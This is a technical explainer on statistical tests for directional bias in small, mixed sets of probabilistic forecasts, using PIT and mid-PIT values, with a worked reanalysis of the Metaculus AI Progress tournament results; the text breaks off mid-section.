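# Testing small, mixed sets of forecasts for directional bias

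## What is directional bias in a set of forecasts?

A set of forecasts has a directional bias when outcomes tend to fall on the same side of the forecasts. A finance ministry that underestimates its deficit nearly every year has such a bias, and so does a panel of experts that regularly underestimates AI systems' test scores. Several misses in a row can fall on the same side by luck, so a test for bias has to allow for this. That is fairly easy with thousands of forecasts of one kind, such as daily temperatures. But an auditor of forecasts about new technology usually has only a few dozen, some about prices and some about test scores, and one event may have affected the outcomes of several at once.

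### Forecasts and resolutions

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether US unemployment will stay above 5% through November 2021, the forecaster gives one probability. On a numeric question, the forecaster spreads 100% of probability over a range of values, giving more to the values that seem more likely. A date question works the same way, with a range of dates. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts from a large community, hosts all three types, and the examples here come from its help pages.

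A question resolves when its outcome is known and the platform's administrators record it. The unemployment question resolved No. A question about new jobless claims in July 2021 resolved as 395 thousand, and one about the next international public health emergency resolved as 23 July 2022, the day the World Health Organization declared it. Sometimes the result lies outside the range forecasters were given. The scale for the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster ended at 29 March 2022, and the question resolved as later than that because the booster had not yet flown. Metaculus marks a question Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened and Annulled when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed, and it scores neither.

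### Calibration

Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. On numeric questions, half the results should fall below the forecaster's medians (the median is the value with half the probability on each side), and half should fall inside the "middle half", between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the forecast.

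*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) reviews the many formal definitions of calibration that statisticians have proposed, starting from their shared principle that outcomes should look like random draws from the forecast distributions. The strictest definition requires this separately for every distribution the forecaster issues, which is hard to check in practice except for yes-or-no questions. Auditors therefore use weaker definitions, which a flawed forecaster can sometimes satisfy.

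Calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*), so nobody can judge it from the forecasts alone. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. For example, someone who forecasts the city's long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated but gives little help in predicting whether it will rain tomorrow. Directional bias is one kind of miscalibration, and it is easy to confuse with others.

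### Four patterns in ten forecasts

Suppose a forecaster predicts the coming year's passenger numbers for each of a city's ten bus, tram and ferry services. Each forecast has a median and a middle half. The numbers in the table are invented.

| What is going on | Results above the median | Results inside the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecasts, average luck | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Bias in one direction | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
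| Forecasts too narrow | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Random noise | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| One unlucky year | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The biased forecaster perhaps copies last year's figures and forgets that the city is growing. That habit will also bias next year's forecasts low, and raising every forecast would correct the bias.

Forecasts with ranges that are too narrow miss on both sides. For example, five of ten results might be higher than forecast and five lower, while nine of the ten fall outside ranges that should have contained about half of them. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) call such forecasts overconfident or under-dispersed in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, a guide to software for scoring forecasts. The forecaster needs wider ranges, since moving them up or down would not help.

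Noise also produces lopsided counts. In about a third of all sets of ten forecasts, a calibrated forecaster will see seven or more outcomes fall on the same side of the forecasts. If seven fall above and the forecaster responds by raising next year's forecasts, that makes the forecasts worse.

The unlucky year's row is identical to the biased forecaster's. Fuel prices doubled in March, drivers left their cars at home, and nine services carried more people than their median forecasts. The forecaster may have given a fuel shock a fair chance of one in twenty. Although ten results came in, they reflect only one surprise. The counts alone can't distinguish this from bias, so the auditor has to find out why the results moved or wait for more years.

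### The PIT value

Counting results above and below the median ignores how far from it they fell. The PIT value (probability integral transform) captures this by giving the probability the forecaster had placed at or below the result that occurred. In an example from the Metaculus help pages, the community put 83% of its probability for a numeric question below 136, while one user put only 7% there. If the answer had turned out to be 136, the community's PIT value would have been 0.83 and the user's 0.07. That result would have been fairly high relative to the community's forecast and surprisingly low relative to the user's.

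An outcome at the median has a PIT value of 0.5. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with as many between 0 and 0.1 as between 0.5 and 0.6. When outcomes are repeatedly higher than forecast, the values cluster near 1.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and standard errors

An uneven count or a pile-up near 1 could still be luck. The usual way to check is to assume that the forecasts are calibrated, so that any such pattern is luck, and see how unusual the data would then be. This assumption is called the null hypothesis.

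If the forecaster is calibrated, each result has an even chance of landing above its median. If the results are also independent, so that knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, ten results can fall above or below their medians in 1,024 equally likely ways. Exactly nine fall on the same side in 20 of these, and all ten do in 2. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as nine to one is therefore 22/1,024, or about 0.02. This is the p-value for a nine-to-one split, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, many researchers call a p-value of 0.05 or less "statistically significant".

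Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list 25 ways people misread p-values and related statistics. A p-value of 0.02 does not mean there is a 2% chance that the forecaster is calibrated, because the p-value is calculated assuming calibration. A large p-value is not evidence of calibration either. The seven-to-three split has a p-value of 0.34, but it is also the most likely split for a forecaster whose results beat the median 70% of the time, which is a serious bias.

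A small p-value can result from the failure of any assumption in the calculation, not just the one of interest. In the year of the fuel shock, the split is nine to one and the p-value is 0.02 even though the forecaster is unbiased, because the forecasts are not independent. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied settings because forecasts, and so their PIT values, often move together.

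A standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the average that unlimited data would give. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of blood sugar measured in 36 people. The readings had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 30 mg/dL. Dividing by the square root of 36 gives a standard error of 5 mg/dL, so the population's average is probably within two standard errors, or 10 mg/dL, of the sample's average.

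The same arithmetic works for PIT values. Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the average of ten independent ones has a standard error of about 0.09. The expected average for calibrated forecasts is 0.5, and luck can easily produce 0.6 but would rarely produce 0.75. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.

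### The Metaculus tournament record

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned a set of forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus. The resulting tournament, *Forecasting AI Progress*, opened in December 2020 with $50,000 in prizes. Metaculus planned three rounds of about 30 questions each, with horizons of 6, 12 and 24 months. It explained in its announcement, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), that every round would also include longer-range questions, which would resolve only after the judging.

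Javier Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the tournament's results for Open Philanthropy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously, all of them numeric. For each he took the "Metaculus prediction", the platform's own aggregate, at the moment the question closed. Metaculus, which retired this aggregate in November 2024, used a model to adjust and weight individual forecasters' predictions, so the forecaster in this record is an algorithm that pools people's forecasts.

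| Category | Resolved questions | Typical subject | Prieto's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | Best score on a standard AI test | Progress underestimated |
| Research papers | 17 | New papers in a subfield by a given date | Progress overestimated |
| Computing hardware | 10 | Supercomputer speed, chip performance per dollar | Progress overestimated |
| Economy | 10 | Share prices, software's share of US GDP | Slightly overestimated, inconclusive |

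Prieto first had to decide which outcomes count as "faster", a step known as direction coding. On most questions a higher number means more progress, but perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so a lower number is better. On one perplexity question for January 2022, the median forecast was 21.46 and the result was 20.25, which gave a raw PIT value of 0.08. He reverse-coded it to 0.92 so that high values always mean that progress beat the forecast.

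Coding the direction of a question takes judgement, even when the arithmetic is simple. Two of the ten hardware questions were about the United States' share of the world's supercomputing power, with a higher share coded as faster progress. That share can rise without any machine getting faster, for instance if another country stops reporting its supercomputers.

Prieto found no evidence of bias when he pooled all 69 questions. His Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution of PIT values and a uniform one, did not reject calibration at the 0.05 level. He then described the values as uniformly distributed, but failing to reject calibration does not establish that. Opposite biases in different categories could cancel out in the pool, and his breakdown by category suggests that they did.

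He compared the categories using 95% confidence intervals, which extend roughly two standard errors either side of an average, and a regression with benchmarks as the baseline. The interval for benchmarks did not overlap those for papers or hardware, and it overlapped the one for the economy by only two percentage points. The regression gave p-values below 0.01 for each of the other categories. Both calculations treat the questions as independent, but many of them were about the same quantity at successive dates.

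Prieto took the results to mean that AI may advance surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while public attention and economic effects lag behind. He had doubts about this interpretation because the supercomputers in the hardware questions mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI, and counts of new papers over six months may follow the conference calendar more than the growth of the field.

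Some of the misses were very large. The median forecast for graphics-chip performance per dollar in January 2022 was 68.8, and the result was 23.2. A post-pandemic price spike, which he attributed to supply disruption and demand from cryptocurrency miners, caused that miss and another on the same measure seven months earlier. This is a real case of the problem in the fuel shock example.

Prieto also reported that when a forecast was too bullish, the result fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. The rows he published show the opposite, with 14 results below the 10th percentile and 24 between the 10th and the 50th. But 14 is still more than calibrated forecasts would produce, since only one in five of those 38 low results, or about eight, should fall below the 10th percentile. The excess could come from forecasts that were too narrow or too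 high, or from a few shared shocks.

The record's outcomes date from 2021 to 2023, and most came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it doesn't show how well anyone forecasts AI now. It is useful because every row is public, with the forecast quartiles, the result and the PIT value, and anyone can redo the calculations. Doing so reveals a few errors. For example, in the row on the largest AI training run by January 2022, the result is between the forecast's 25th percentile and its median, so the PIT value should be between 0.25 and 0.5, but the sheet has 0.12. Errors like this would shift a category's average by a few hundredths at most.

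Prieto warned that nobody else had thoroughly vetted his results. His one pooled test detected no directional bias, and his results for four categories, the smallest with ten questions each, seemed to disagree. It is unclear which of these findings to believe.

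## How does the probability integral transform show bias, and which test should be used?

Prieto's Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is one of at least seven that an auditor could run on the same 69 PIT values. All seven check whether the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they differ in the kinds of unevenness they can detect. Some are good at detecting forecasts of the wrong width but poor at detecting ones that are too low, which matters a good deal with only a few dozen questions.

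### Why calibrated forecasts give uniform PIT values

Let F(y) be the probability that a forecast gives to a result at or below y. If the outcome is Y, the PIT value is U = F(Y). Suppose the forecast is right, so that Y really follows F, and suppose F rises smoothly without jumps. Then for any number u between 0 and 1,

P(U ≤ u) = P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u,

where F⁻¹(u) is the value that the forecast expects the outcome to stay at or below with probability u. So U has a 30% chance of being at most 0.3 and an 80% chance of being at most 0.8, which is what it means for U to be uniform. The subject of the forecast has dropped out of the result, and that is why an auditor can put share prices and supercomputer speeds into one set. The proof fails for yes-or-no questions, where F jumps, and they need separate treatment.

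The idea dates to at least 1952, when Rosenblatt's *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* showed how to turn several related quantities into independent uniform numbers. The first number is the probability of a value at or below the one observed for the first quantity. The second is the same probability for the second quantity, given the observed value of the first, and so on. Rosenblatt suggested checking the results with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test or by counting how many fell in cells of equal probability. He also warned that the quantities can go in any order and each order gives different numbers, so an experimenter could try them all and keep the one with the preferred answer. He noted that this can happen wherever several tests are available.

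Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed PIT values as a way to judge forecasters using only their forecasts and the outcomes. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, developed the method for economists and tried it on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index.

Diebold and his co-authors also proved that PIT values are independent as well as uniform when each forecast is correct given all the earlier outcomes. The next PIT value is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever has happened so far. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's temperature every evening can satisfy this condition. In the Metaculus tournament, many questions were open at once, and forecasters could not revise one forecast after seeing how another had turned out. Calibration would still make each PIT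 value uniform, but it would not make them independent.

### The shapes of the histogram

Suppose the forecast has density f but the outcome has a different density, g. Diebold and colleagues showed that the PIT value then has density g(y)/f(y) at u, where y = F⁻¹(u). A histogram of PIT values therefore estimates how often outcomes fell in each part of the forecast distribution, relative to how often the forecast predicted they would.

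Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, illustrate the main shapes by simulating 100,000 outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and comparing them with forecasts that are wrong in known ways. The percentages in the table follow from their settings.

| Forecast | Error | Shape | PIT values in lowest tenth | In middle fifth | In highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
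| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | None | Flat | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | Too high | Downward slope | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.75 | Too narrow | U | 17% | 15% | 17% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | Too wide | Hump | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% |

Forecasts that are too low give the mirror image of the second row, a slope that rises to the right.

These shapes are hard to see in 69 outcomes, though they are easy to see in 100,000. If the forecasts are calibrated, each bar of a ten-bar histogram should hold about seven PIT values, but a given bar could easily hold anywhere from 2 to 12 by chance.

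A flat histogram can also be misleading. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 values from a process with calm and turbulent spells, used the first half to build several forecasting methods and tested them on the second half. One method issued the same long-run distribution every time. Its forecasts were too wide in calm spells and too narrow in turbulent ones, but these errors cancelled out and the histogram was very nearly flat. They detected the fault only by checking whether large deviations from the average PIT value tended to follow one another.

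### Tests against any departure from uniformity

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two quantities at every u: the share of PIT values at or below u, written Fₙ(u), and u itself, which is the share that calibrated forecasts would give on average. The statistic is the largest gap:

D = max |Fₙ(u) − u|.

With 69 independent values, D has to reach about 0.16 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Lis (2026) explains the mathematics behind this threshold in *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform*. If the forecasts are calibrated, the gap at u has variance u(1 − u)/n, so it varies most by chance in the middle of the range and hardly at all near 0 and 1. Because the test uses the same threshold everywhere, it is fairly good at detecting shifts in the middle but poor at detecting an excess of extreme results.

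The Anderson-Darling test corrects for this by dividing each squared gap by u(1 − u) and adding up over the whole range:

A² = n ∫ (Fₙ(u) − u)² / (u(1 − u)) du.

An A² value above about 2.5 is significant at the 0.05 level. The test is most sensitive in the tails, and a single PIT value of exactly 0 or 1 makes A² infinite.

The chi-square test divides the range into k equal bins and compares the count O in each bin with the expected count E = n/k:

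X² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

The auditor compares X² with a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. X² does not depend on the order of the bins, so counts that climb steadily from left to right give the same value as those counts shuffled, though only the first pattern looks like directional bias. The result can also depend on where the auditor draws the bin edges.

Economists often use several tests together. For example, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2013) applied Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Anderson-Darling and Berkowitz tests to forecasts of output growth and inflation. Diebold and colleagues thought tests like Kolmogorov-Smirnov were of little practical value by themselves, because a rejection doesn't show what is wrong with the forecasts. They preferred to look at histograms, with an interval for each bar, and to use formal tests as a supplement.

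### Tests aimed at direction

The simplest test for a slope takes the average PIT value, Ū, and divides its distance from 0.5 by its standard error. Uniform values have variance 1/12, so for n independent questions this gives

z = (Ū − 0.5) × √(12n).

A z beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 0.05 level. The test responds to directional bias, and a symmetrical U or hump in the PIT values leaves Ū at 0.5. But forecasts that are too narrow spread the PIT values out, which makes Ū noisier than the formula assumes. With forecasts as narrow as those in the table and no directional bias, the test would give a significant result about 9% of the time instead of 5%. An auditor can allow for this by replacing 1/12 with the variance of the PIT values.

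The sign test is the coin-toss calculation that gave the nine-to-one split a p-value of 0.02. It uses only the medians, so forecasts that are too wide or too narrow do not affect it. However, it counts a result just above the median the same as one far above it. If the forecasts are normal distributions that are all slightly too low, the sign test needs about one and a half times as many questions as the mean test to have the same chance of detecting the bias.

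Dawid's earlier paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) contains a warning about the sign test. In its example, a forecaster makes a very large number of forecasts about seemingly unrelated quantities and learns that 80% of the results were above the forecast medians. Under the coin-toss calculation, this is almost impossible. One reading is that the medians were too low. The lesson Dawid reports from an earlier writer is that the forecaster was wrong to treat the quantities as independent, since one person made all the estimates and they could share that person's mistakes.

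### Tests that measure several features

Jeremy Berkowitz's test, from 2001, converts each PIT value to a normal score, the value x that a standard normal variable stays below with probability u. If the forecasts are calibrated, the scores have mean 0 and variance 1. The auditor finds the mean and variance that fit the scores best and measures how much better they fit than 0 and 1. For independent questions this gives

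LR = Σ x² − n − n ln s²,

where s² is the variance of the scores, and the auditor compares LR with a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The test responds to shifts and to errors in width, both at once, so a rejection need not mean that there is a directional bias. Berkowitz's original version also tests whether each score is related to the one before it. That is useful for a series of daily forecasts and has no obvious meaning for a mixed set of questions in no particular order.

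Knüppel (2011), in *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, points out that normal scores can be infinite in practice. When a result is far outside the forecast, its PIT value may be so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 0 or 1.

His own tests avoid the conversion. He rescales each PIT value to y = √12 × (u − 0.5), which for calibrated forecasts has mean 0 and variance 1. The averages of its third and fourth powers should be 0 and 1.8. The auditor chooses which of the four averages to test, collects their distances from the expected values in a vector d, and calculates

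α = n d′ Ω⁻¹ d,

where Ω describes how much these averages vary by luck and how they move together. Knüppel estimates Ω in a way that allows for correlation between successive forecasts, which arises when, say, a central bank forecasts inflation six months ahead every month. If the questions are independent and the auditor uses only the first average, with its variance under calibration, α is simply the square of the mean test's z.

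Knüppel simulated the half-standard-deviation error from the second row of the table, but in the opposite direction, with samples of 50 to 1,000. The Berkowitz test and the test of the first average detected it most often. Adding the averages of the third and fourth powers made detection less likely, and he suggests that auditors with very small samples may want to test the first average alone. When he used normal scores, with 200 observations and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the versions using all four averages rejected calibrated forecasts between 13% and 35% of the time. With the rescaled PIT values, the worst rate for the versions he recommends was about 7%.

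Jerzy Neyman's smooth test, from 1937, separates the features. It measures how closely the histogram resembles each of a sequence of curves: first a straight slope, then a U, then curves with more bends. The first two components are

V₁ = √(12/n) × Σ (u − 0.5)

V₂ = √(5/n) × Σ (6u² − 6u + 1).

The first component is exactly the z of the mean test. The second is positive when the forecasts are too narrow and negative when they are too wide. If the forecasts are calibrated, each component is roughly standard normal, and the components are uncorrelated. The overall test adds the squares of the first k components and compares the total with a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom. When the questions are independent, this is Knüppel's test with the first k powers and the exact Ω.

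### Why a broad test is weaker against a slope

Including more of Neyman's components makes the test less sensitive to directional bias. Suppose progress beats the forecasts by enough to give V₁ an average of 2.5, which corresponds to an average PIT value of about 0.59 with 69 independent questions. The bias then adds about 6.25 (2.5²) to the test statistic, however many components the auditor includes. But the threshold rises from 3.84 for one component to 5.99 for two, 9.49 for four and 16.92 for nine, because each additional component adds its own noise.

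The mean test would detect this bias about 71% of the time. Neyman's test would detect it about 60% of the time with two components and 49% with four. A chi-square test on ten bins, which has nine degrees of freedom, would detect it about 35% of the time. The broader tests have less power on the same forecasts and outcomes only because they are also sensitive to kinds of error that are not present.

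The mean test has the opposite weakness. It usually misses forecasts that are far too narrow on both sides, which a broad test will often detect. The choice depends on the question, and for directional bias in a few dozen forecasts, the mean test is the best default. An auditor should choose the test before seeing the outcomes, because anyone who runs all seven and picks the smallest p-value is doing what Rosenblatt described. It is sensible to also report V₂ as a separate description of width.

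### PIT values calculated from samples

All of these tests assume that the forecaster stated a full distribution. Sometimes the forecast is a sample instead, such as last year's daily changes in a share price, and the PIT value is the fraction of the sample below the outcome. Banks calculate PIT values this way when they check their risk models, and the European Central Bank recommends a test of this kind.

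Lis showed that the usual thresholds are wrong when every outcome is compared with one shared sample. The sample differs from the true distribution by chance, and the same error affects every PIT value, so the values are not independent uniform draws. With m outcomes and n values in the sample, the gaps that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures vary in proportion to √(1/m + 1/n), but the usual thresholds are based on √(1/m) alone. With 69 outcomes and a sample of 252, the gaps would be about 13% larger than those thresholds account for, and calibrated forecasts would fail too often. In his simulations, the statistic behaved almost exactly like the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which suggests using the two-sample test's thresholds. The problem largely disappeared when each outcome had its own independent sample, because the errors averaged out.

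Dependence can also make a test too lenient. Statisticians often check a model by leaving out one observation, fitting the model to the rest and calculating the PIT value of the omitted observation. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, proved that these values are dependent, since any two of the fits share nearly all their data. The values are more evenly spread than independent ones would be, so ordinary tests reject less often than they should. The paper proposes tests that calculate a p-value for each PIT value and combine the p-values in a way that remains valid under dependence.

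Neither problem directly affects the Metaculus record, because forecasters gave a separate distribution for each question. The record's results are still dependent in other ways.

### The 69 questions, pooled

The calculations here use the 69 PIT values that Prieto published, which follow his direction coding and are rounded to whole percentages. The calculations treat the questions as independent, so the p-values are too small if results moved together.

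The average PIT value is 0.437, which is below 0.5, so results tended to fall short of the forecasts, and AI progress was on the whole a little slower than forecasters expected. From the lowest tenth of the range to the highest, the counts are 14, 8, 6, 4, 8, 8, 5, 2, 6 and 8, where calibrated forecasts would average 6.9 per tenth. The lowest tenth has too many values and the highest has slightly too many, so the distribution looks more like a lopsided U than a slope.

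| Test | Result | P-value | P-value after adjusting three values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 38 below the median, 29 above, 2 on it | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | D = 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Chi-square, ten bins | X² = 13.5 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Mean PIT value | z = −1.8 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Neyman, two components | V₁² + V₂² = 8.6 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Anderson-Darling | A² = 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
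| Berkowitz | LR = 13.6 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The sign test alone shows nothing unusual (the table gives the exact p-value, and a common approximation gives 0.27). The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also fails to reject, in agreement with Prieto, and the mean test comes close to the conventional threshold. All three can be run on the same spreadsheet in a few minutes, and a report could quote any of them as the test for bias.

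The chi-square result depends on how the PIT values are binned. With five bins instead of ten, the p-value is 0.05 if the two PIT values of exactly 0.20 go in the lowest bin and 0.15 if they go in the second-lowest.

The three smallest p-values in the table come from tests that respond strongly to extreme results or to width. Twelve of the 69 transformed values are 0.04 or lower, where calibrated forecasts would produce about three. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives this gap the same weight as an equal gap in the middle of the range, while the Anderson-Darling test gives it much more. Neyman's second component, which responds to width, is 2.3, compared with 1.8 for the slope, so the pooled record is stronger evidence that the forecasts were too narrow than that they were too high.

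Even that evidence depends partly on five PIT values that the sheet gives as 0%. Neither Anderson-Darling nor Berkowitz's test can use a value of 0, so the table replaces each with 0.0025, halfway between 0 and the largest number that rounds to 0%. Using 0.0001 would reduce Berkowitz's p-value from 0.001 to about one in a million. An auditor should distrust a result that changes so much with an arbitrary choice. In the mean test, by contrast, one question can move the average by at most 1/69.

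Two of the five are the graphics-chip questions affected by the price spike. Of the other three, two asked for the best score on the video game Montezuma's Revenge and one asked for the best score on a test of database queries. All three results were at the bottom of the scale forecasters could use. On one of the game questions, the forecast was concentrated near that lower limit, and the result was only about 3% below the median. Yet the question's PIT value is 0, as if the result had been a big surprise.

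When a forecast puts a lump of probability exactly on the outcome, the PIT value can reasonably be anywhere within the lump, and the midpoint is a fair choice. In all three cases, the forecast put less than a quarter of its probability at or below the result, so the midpoint is at most 0.125, the value used in the table's last column. With that value, the p-values for the three most sensitive tests rise from 0.01 or less to about 0.05, while the mean test's p-value rises only from 0.07 to 0.10.

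The mean test also gives a p-value of 0.10 on the original values if the auditor uses their actual standard deviation, 0.32, instead of the 0.29 expected under calibration. The 95% confidence interval for the average PIT value is then about 0.36 to 0.51. This interval includes 0.5, the value expected with no bias, but also the average expected from forecasts that are too high by about as much as those in the second row of the table of shapes.

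## How can yes-or-no and numeric questions be combined in one test?

All 69 questions in the Metaculus record are numeric, but many sets of forecasts also contain yes-or-no questions. Leaving those out discards information that is especially useful when the set is small, and testing the two kinds separately makes each set even smaller. An auditor can instead put both kinds on one scale and add them up. The ordinary PIT value doesn't work as that scale because it is misleading for yes-or-no questions even when the forecaster is calibrated.

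### Why a yes-or-no outcome has no uniform PIT value

If No counts as 0 and Yes as 1, a forecast that gives Yes a probability of p puts 1 − p of its probability at or below 0 and all of it at or below 1. The PIT value is therefore 1 − p when the answer is No and 1 when it is Yes. For a 30% forecast, the only possible values are 0.7 and 1.

If a calibrated forecaster gives each event a 30% chance, 70% of the questions have a PIT value of 0.7 and the other 30% have a value of 1, for an average of 0.79. Forecasts of 50% give an average PIT value of 0.75, and ten of them would typically produce a z of about 2.7 in the mean test. The auditor would then report that events happened more often than forecast, even though the forecasts were calibrated.

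### The randomised PIT and the mid-PIT

Both of the usual fixes treat the outcome as an interval instead of a point. If the forecast is 30%, No covers 0 to 0.7 and Yes covers 0.7 to 1.

The randomised PIT value is a point picked at random from the interval. Resin and colleagues define it as

Z = F(y−) + R × (F(y) − F(y−)),

where F(y−) is the probability strictly below the result and R is a random number between 0 and 1. A calibrated forecaster who says 30% gets No 70% of the time, so 70% of the points are spread evenly over the lowest 70% of the range and the other 30% over the rest. The points are uniform, as they should be. For a smooth numeric forecast, F(y−) and F(y) are equal, and the formula gives the ordinary PIT value.

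The drawback of randomising is that two auditors with the same data will get different answers. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson, 2015) quotes Stevens, an early proponent of such randomisation, who admitted in 1950 that most people would find the extra random element "repugnant". The added noise can also be larger than the signal. The random draw accounts for a quarter of the variance of Z for a forecast of 50%, and nearly three quarters for a forecast of 10%.

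The mid-PIT value avoids the random draw by taking the middle of the interval, which is also what many draws would average to. It is (1 − p)/2 for No and 1 − p/2 for Yes, so a 30% forecast gives 0.35 or 0.85. The same rule gave 0.125 for the three Metaculus results at the bottom of their scales. Statisticians who have compared the two methods often prefer to remove the randomness. Lee (2024), in *Assessing survival models by interval testing with Poisson-binomial distributions*, uses midpoints for reproducibility and clarity. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) shows that averaging over the draw gives tests more power.

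The distance of the mid-PIT value from 0.5 has a simple form. With o for the outcome (0 or 1):

- If the answer is No, it is (1 − p)/2 − 1/2 = −p/2.
- If the answer is Yes, it is 1 − p/2 − 1/2 = (1 − p)/2.

For a yes-or-no question, the deviation is (o − p)/2, where p is the forecast probability of yes and o is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. If the forecast is calibrated, o has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the deviation has mean 0 and variance p(1 − p)/4. This variance is 0.0625 for a 50% forecast and 0.0225 for a 10% forecast, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, for a numeric question.

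The probability-scale residual, which *Probability-scale residuals for event-time data* (2024) extends to further kinds of data, leads to the same quantity. It compares the outcome with a random draw from the forecast, scoring 1 if the outcome is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if they tie, and averages the score over all draws. For a numeric question this gives 2u − 1, where u is the PIT value, and for a yes-or-no question it gives o − p. Both are twice the deviation from 0.5, so the two kinds of question are on one scale. For a smooth forecast, the bias measure in Bosse and colleagues' software is the same with the sign reversed.

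Questions with several ordered answers can also be included in the test. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to a risk rating of "low", 50% to "medium", 25% to "high" and 5% to "critical", and the rating turns out to be "high". The interval runs from 0.70 to 0.95, so the mid-PIT value is 0.825. Rubin-Delanchy and his co-authors give George Barnard's general formula for the variance, (1 − s)/12, where s is the sum of the cubed probabilities of the possible answers. Here s is about 0.149 and the variance is about 0.071. With two answers, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/4.

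Mid-PIT values from calibrated yes-or-no forecasts average 0.5 but are not uniform. Ten 50% forecasts can produce only the values 0.25 and 0.75, so an auditor should not use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov or Anderson-Darling test on them. The variance in the mean test also needs adjusting. If all the questions had 10% forecasts, using the uniform variance of 1/12 would cut z to about half its proper size and hide real bias.

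### One statistic for both kinds of question

The adjusted mean test adds up all the deviations and divides by the standard deviation of their sum:

z = [Σ (u − 0.5) + Σ (o − p)/2] / √(n/12 + Σ p(1 − p)/4).

The sum over u covers the n numeric questions, and the sums over p cover the yes-or-no questions. With no yes-or-no questions, this is the mean test from before. With no numeric questions, the factors of 2 cancel and leave Σ(o − p) / √Σp(1 − p), which is the number of events minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation of that difference.

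Suppose the forecaster of the city's passenger numbers has four resolved numeric questions, with PIT values of 0.62, 0.91, 0.48 and 0.77. The deviations add up to 0.78. The forecaster also gave a 60% chance that a new tram line would open by June, and it did, which adds 0.20. Finally, the forecaster gave a 30% chance that the council would cut a ferry route, and the council kept it. A cut would have meant fewer passengers, so the auditor recodes this as a 70% forecast that the route would survive, which adds 0.15. (Without the recoding, the same result would have subtracted 0.15.)

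The total is 1.13. Its variance is 4/12 + 0.24/4 + 0.21/4, or about 0.446, so its standard deviation is 0.668. This gives a z of about 1.7 and a p-value of 0.09.

In the unstandardised sum, each question counts in proportion to how uncertain it was. Barnard proposed dividing each deviation by its own standard deviation before summing. That gives a 2% forecast as much weight as a 50% one, and if the 2% event happens, its standardised deviation is 7. In a set of 25 questions, that one event would add 1.4 to z. In the unstandardised sum it adds 0.49, no more than an extreme result on a numeric question. The unstandardised sum is safer for a small audit, where one badly worded question could otherwise decide the result.

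The p-value of 0.09 relies on the sum being roughly normal, which is doubtful with six questions. Rubin-Delanchy and his co-authors proved a limit that holds for any number of independent questions of any kind. If the forecasts are calibrated, the probability that the average mid-PIT value is at least t above 0.5 is at most exp(−6nt²), where n now counts every question. But the limit is loose. In the passenger example it is 0.28, while the normal approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.045 (half the two-sided one, because it counts only results in the direction of interest). Simulation is a better check. Each run draws a uniform number for each numeric question and tosses a weighted coin for each yes-or-no question, and the p-value is the share of many thousands of runs in which the total is at least as large as the real one.

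Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues also tested how much mid-values help, using records of logins between computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The records include a staged cyber-attack. When they combined ordinary p-values with Ronald Fisher's standard method, the main attacking computer ranked joint 8,118th most suspicious out of about 18,000. With mid-p-values, which apply the midpoint rule to p-values, it ranked second.

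### Other tests for yes-or-no forecasts

In 1958 the statistician David Cox proposed fitting a model to the forecasts and outcomes:

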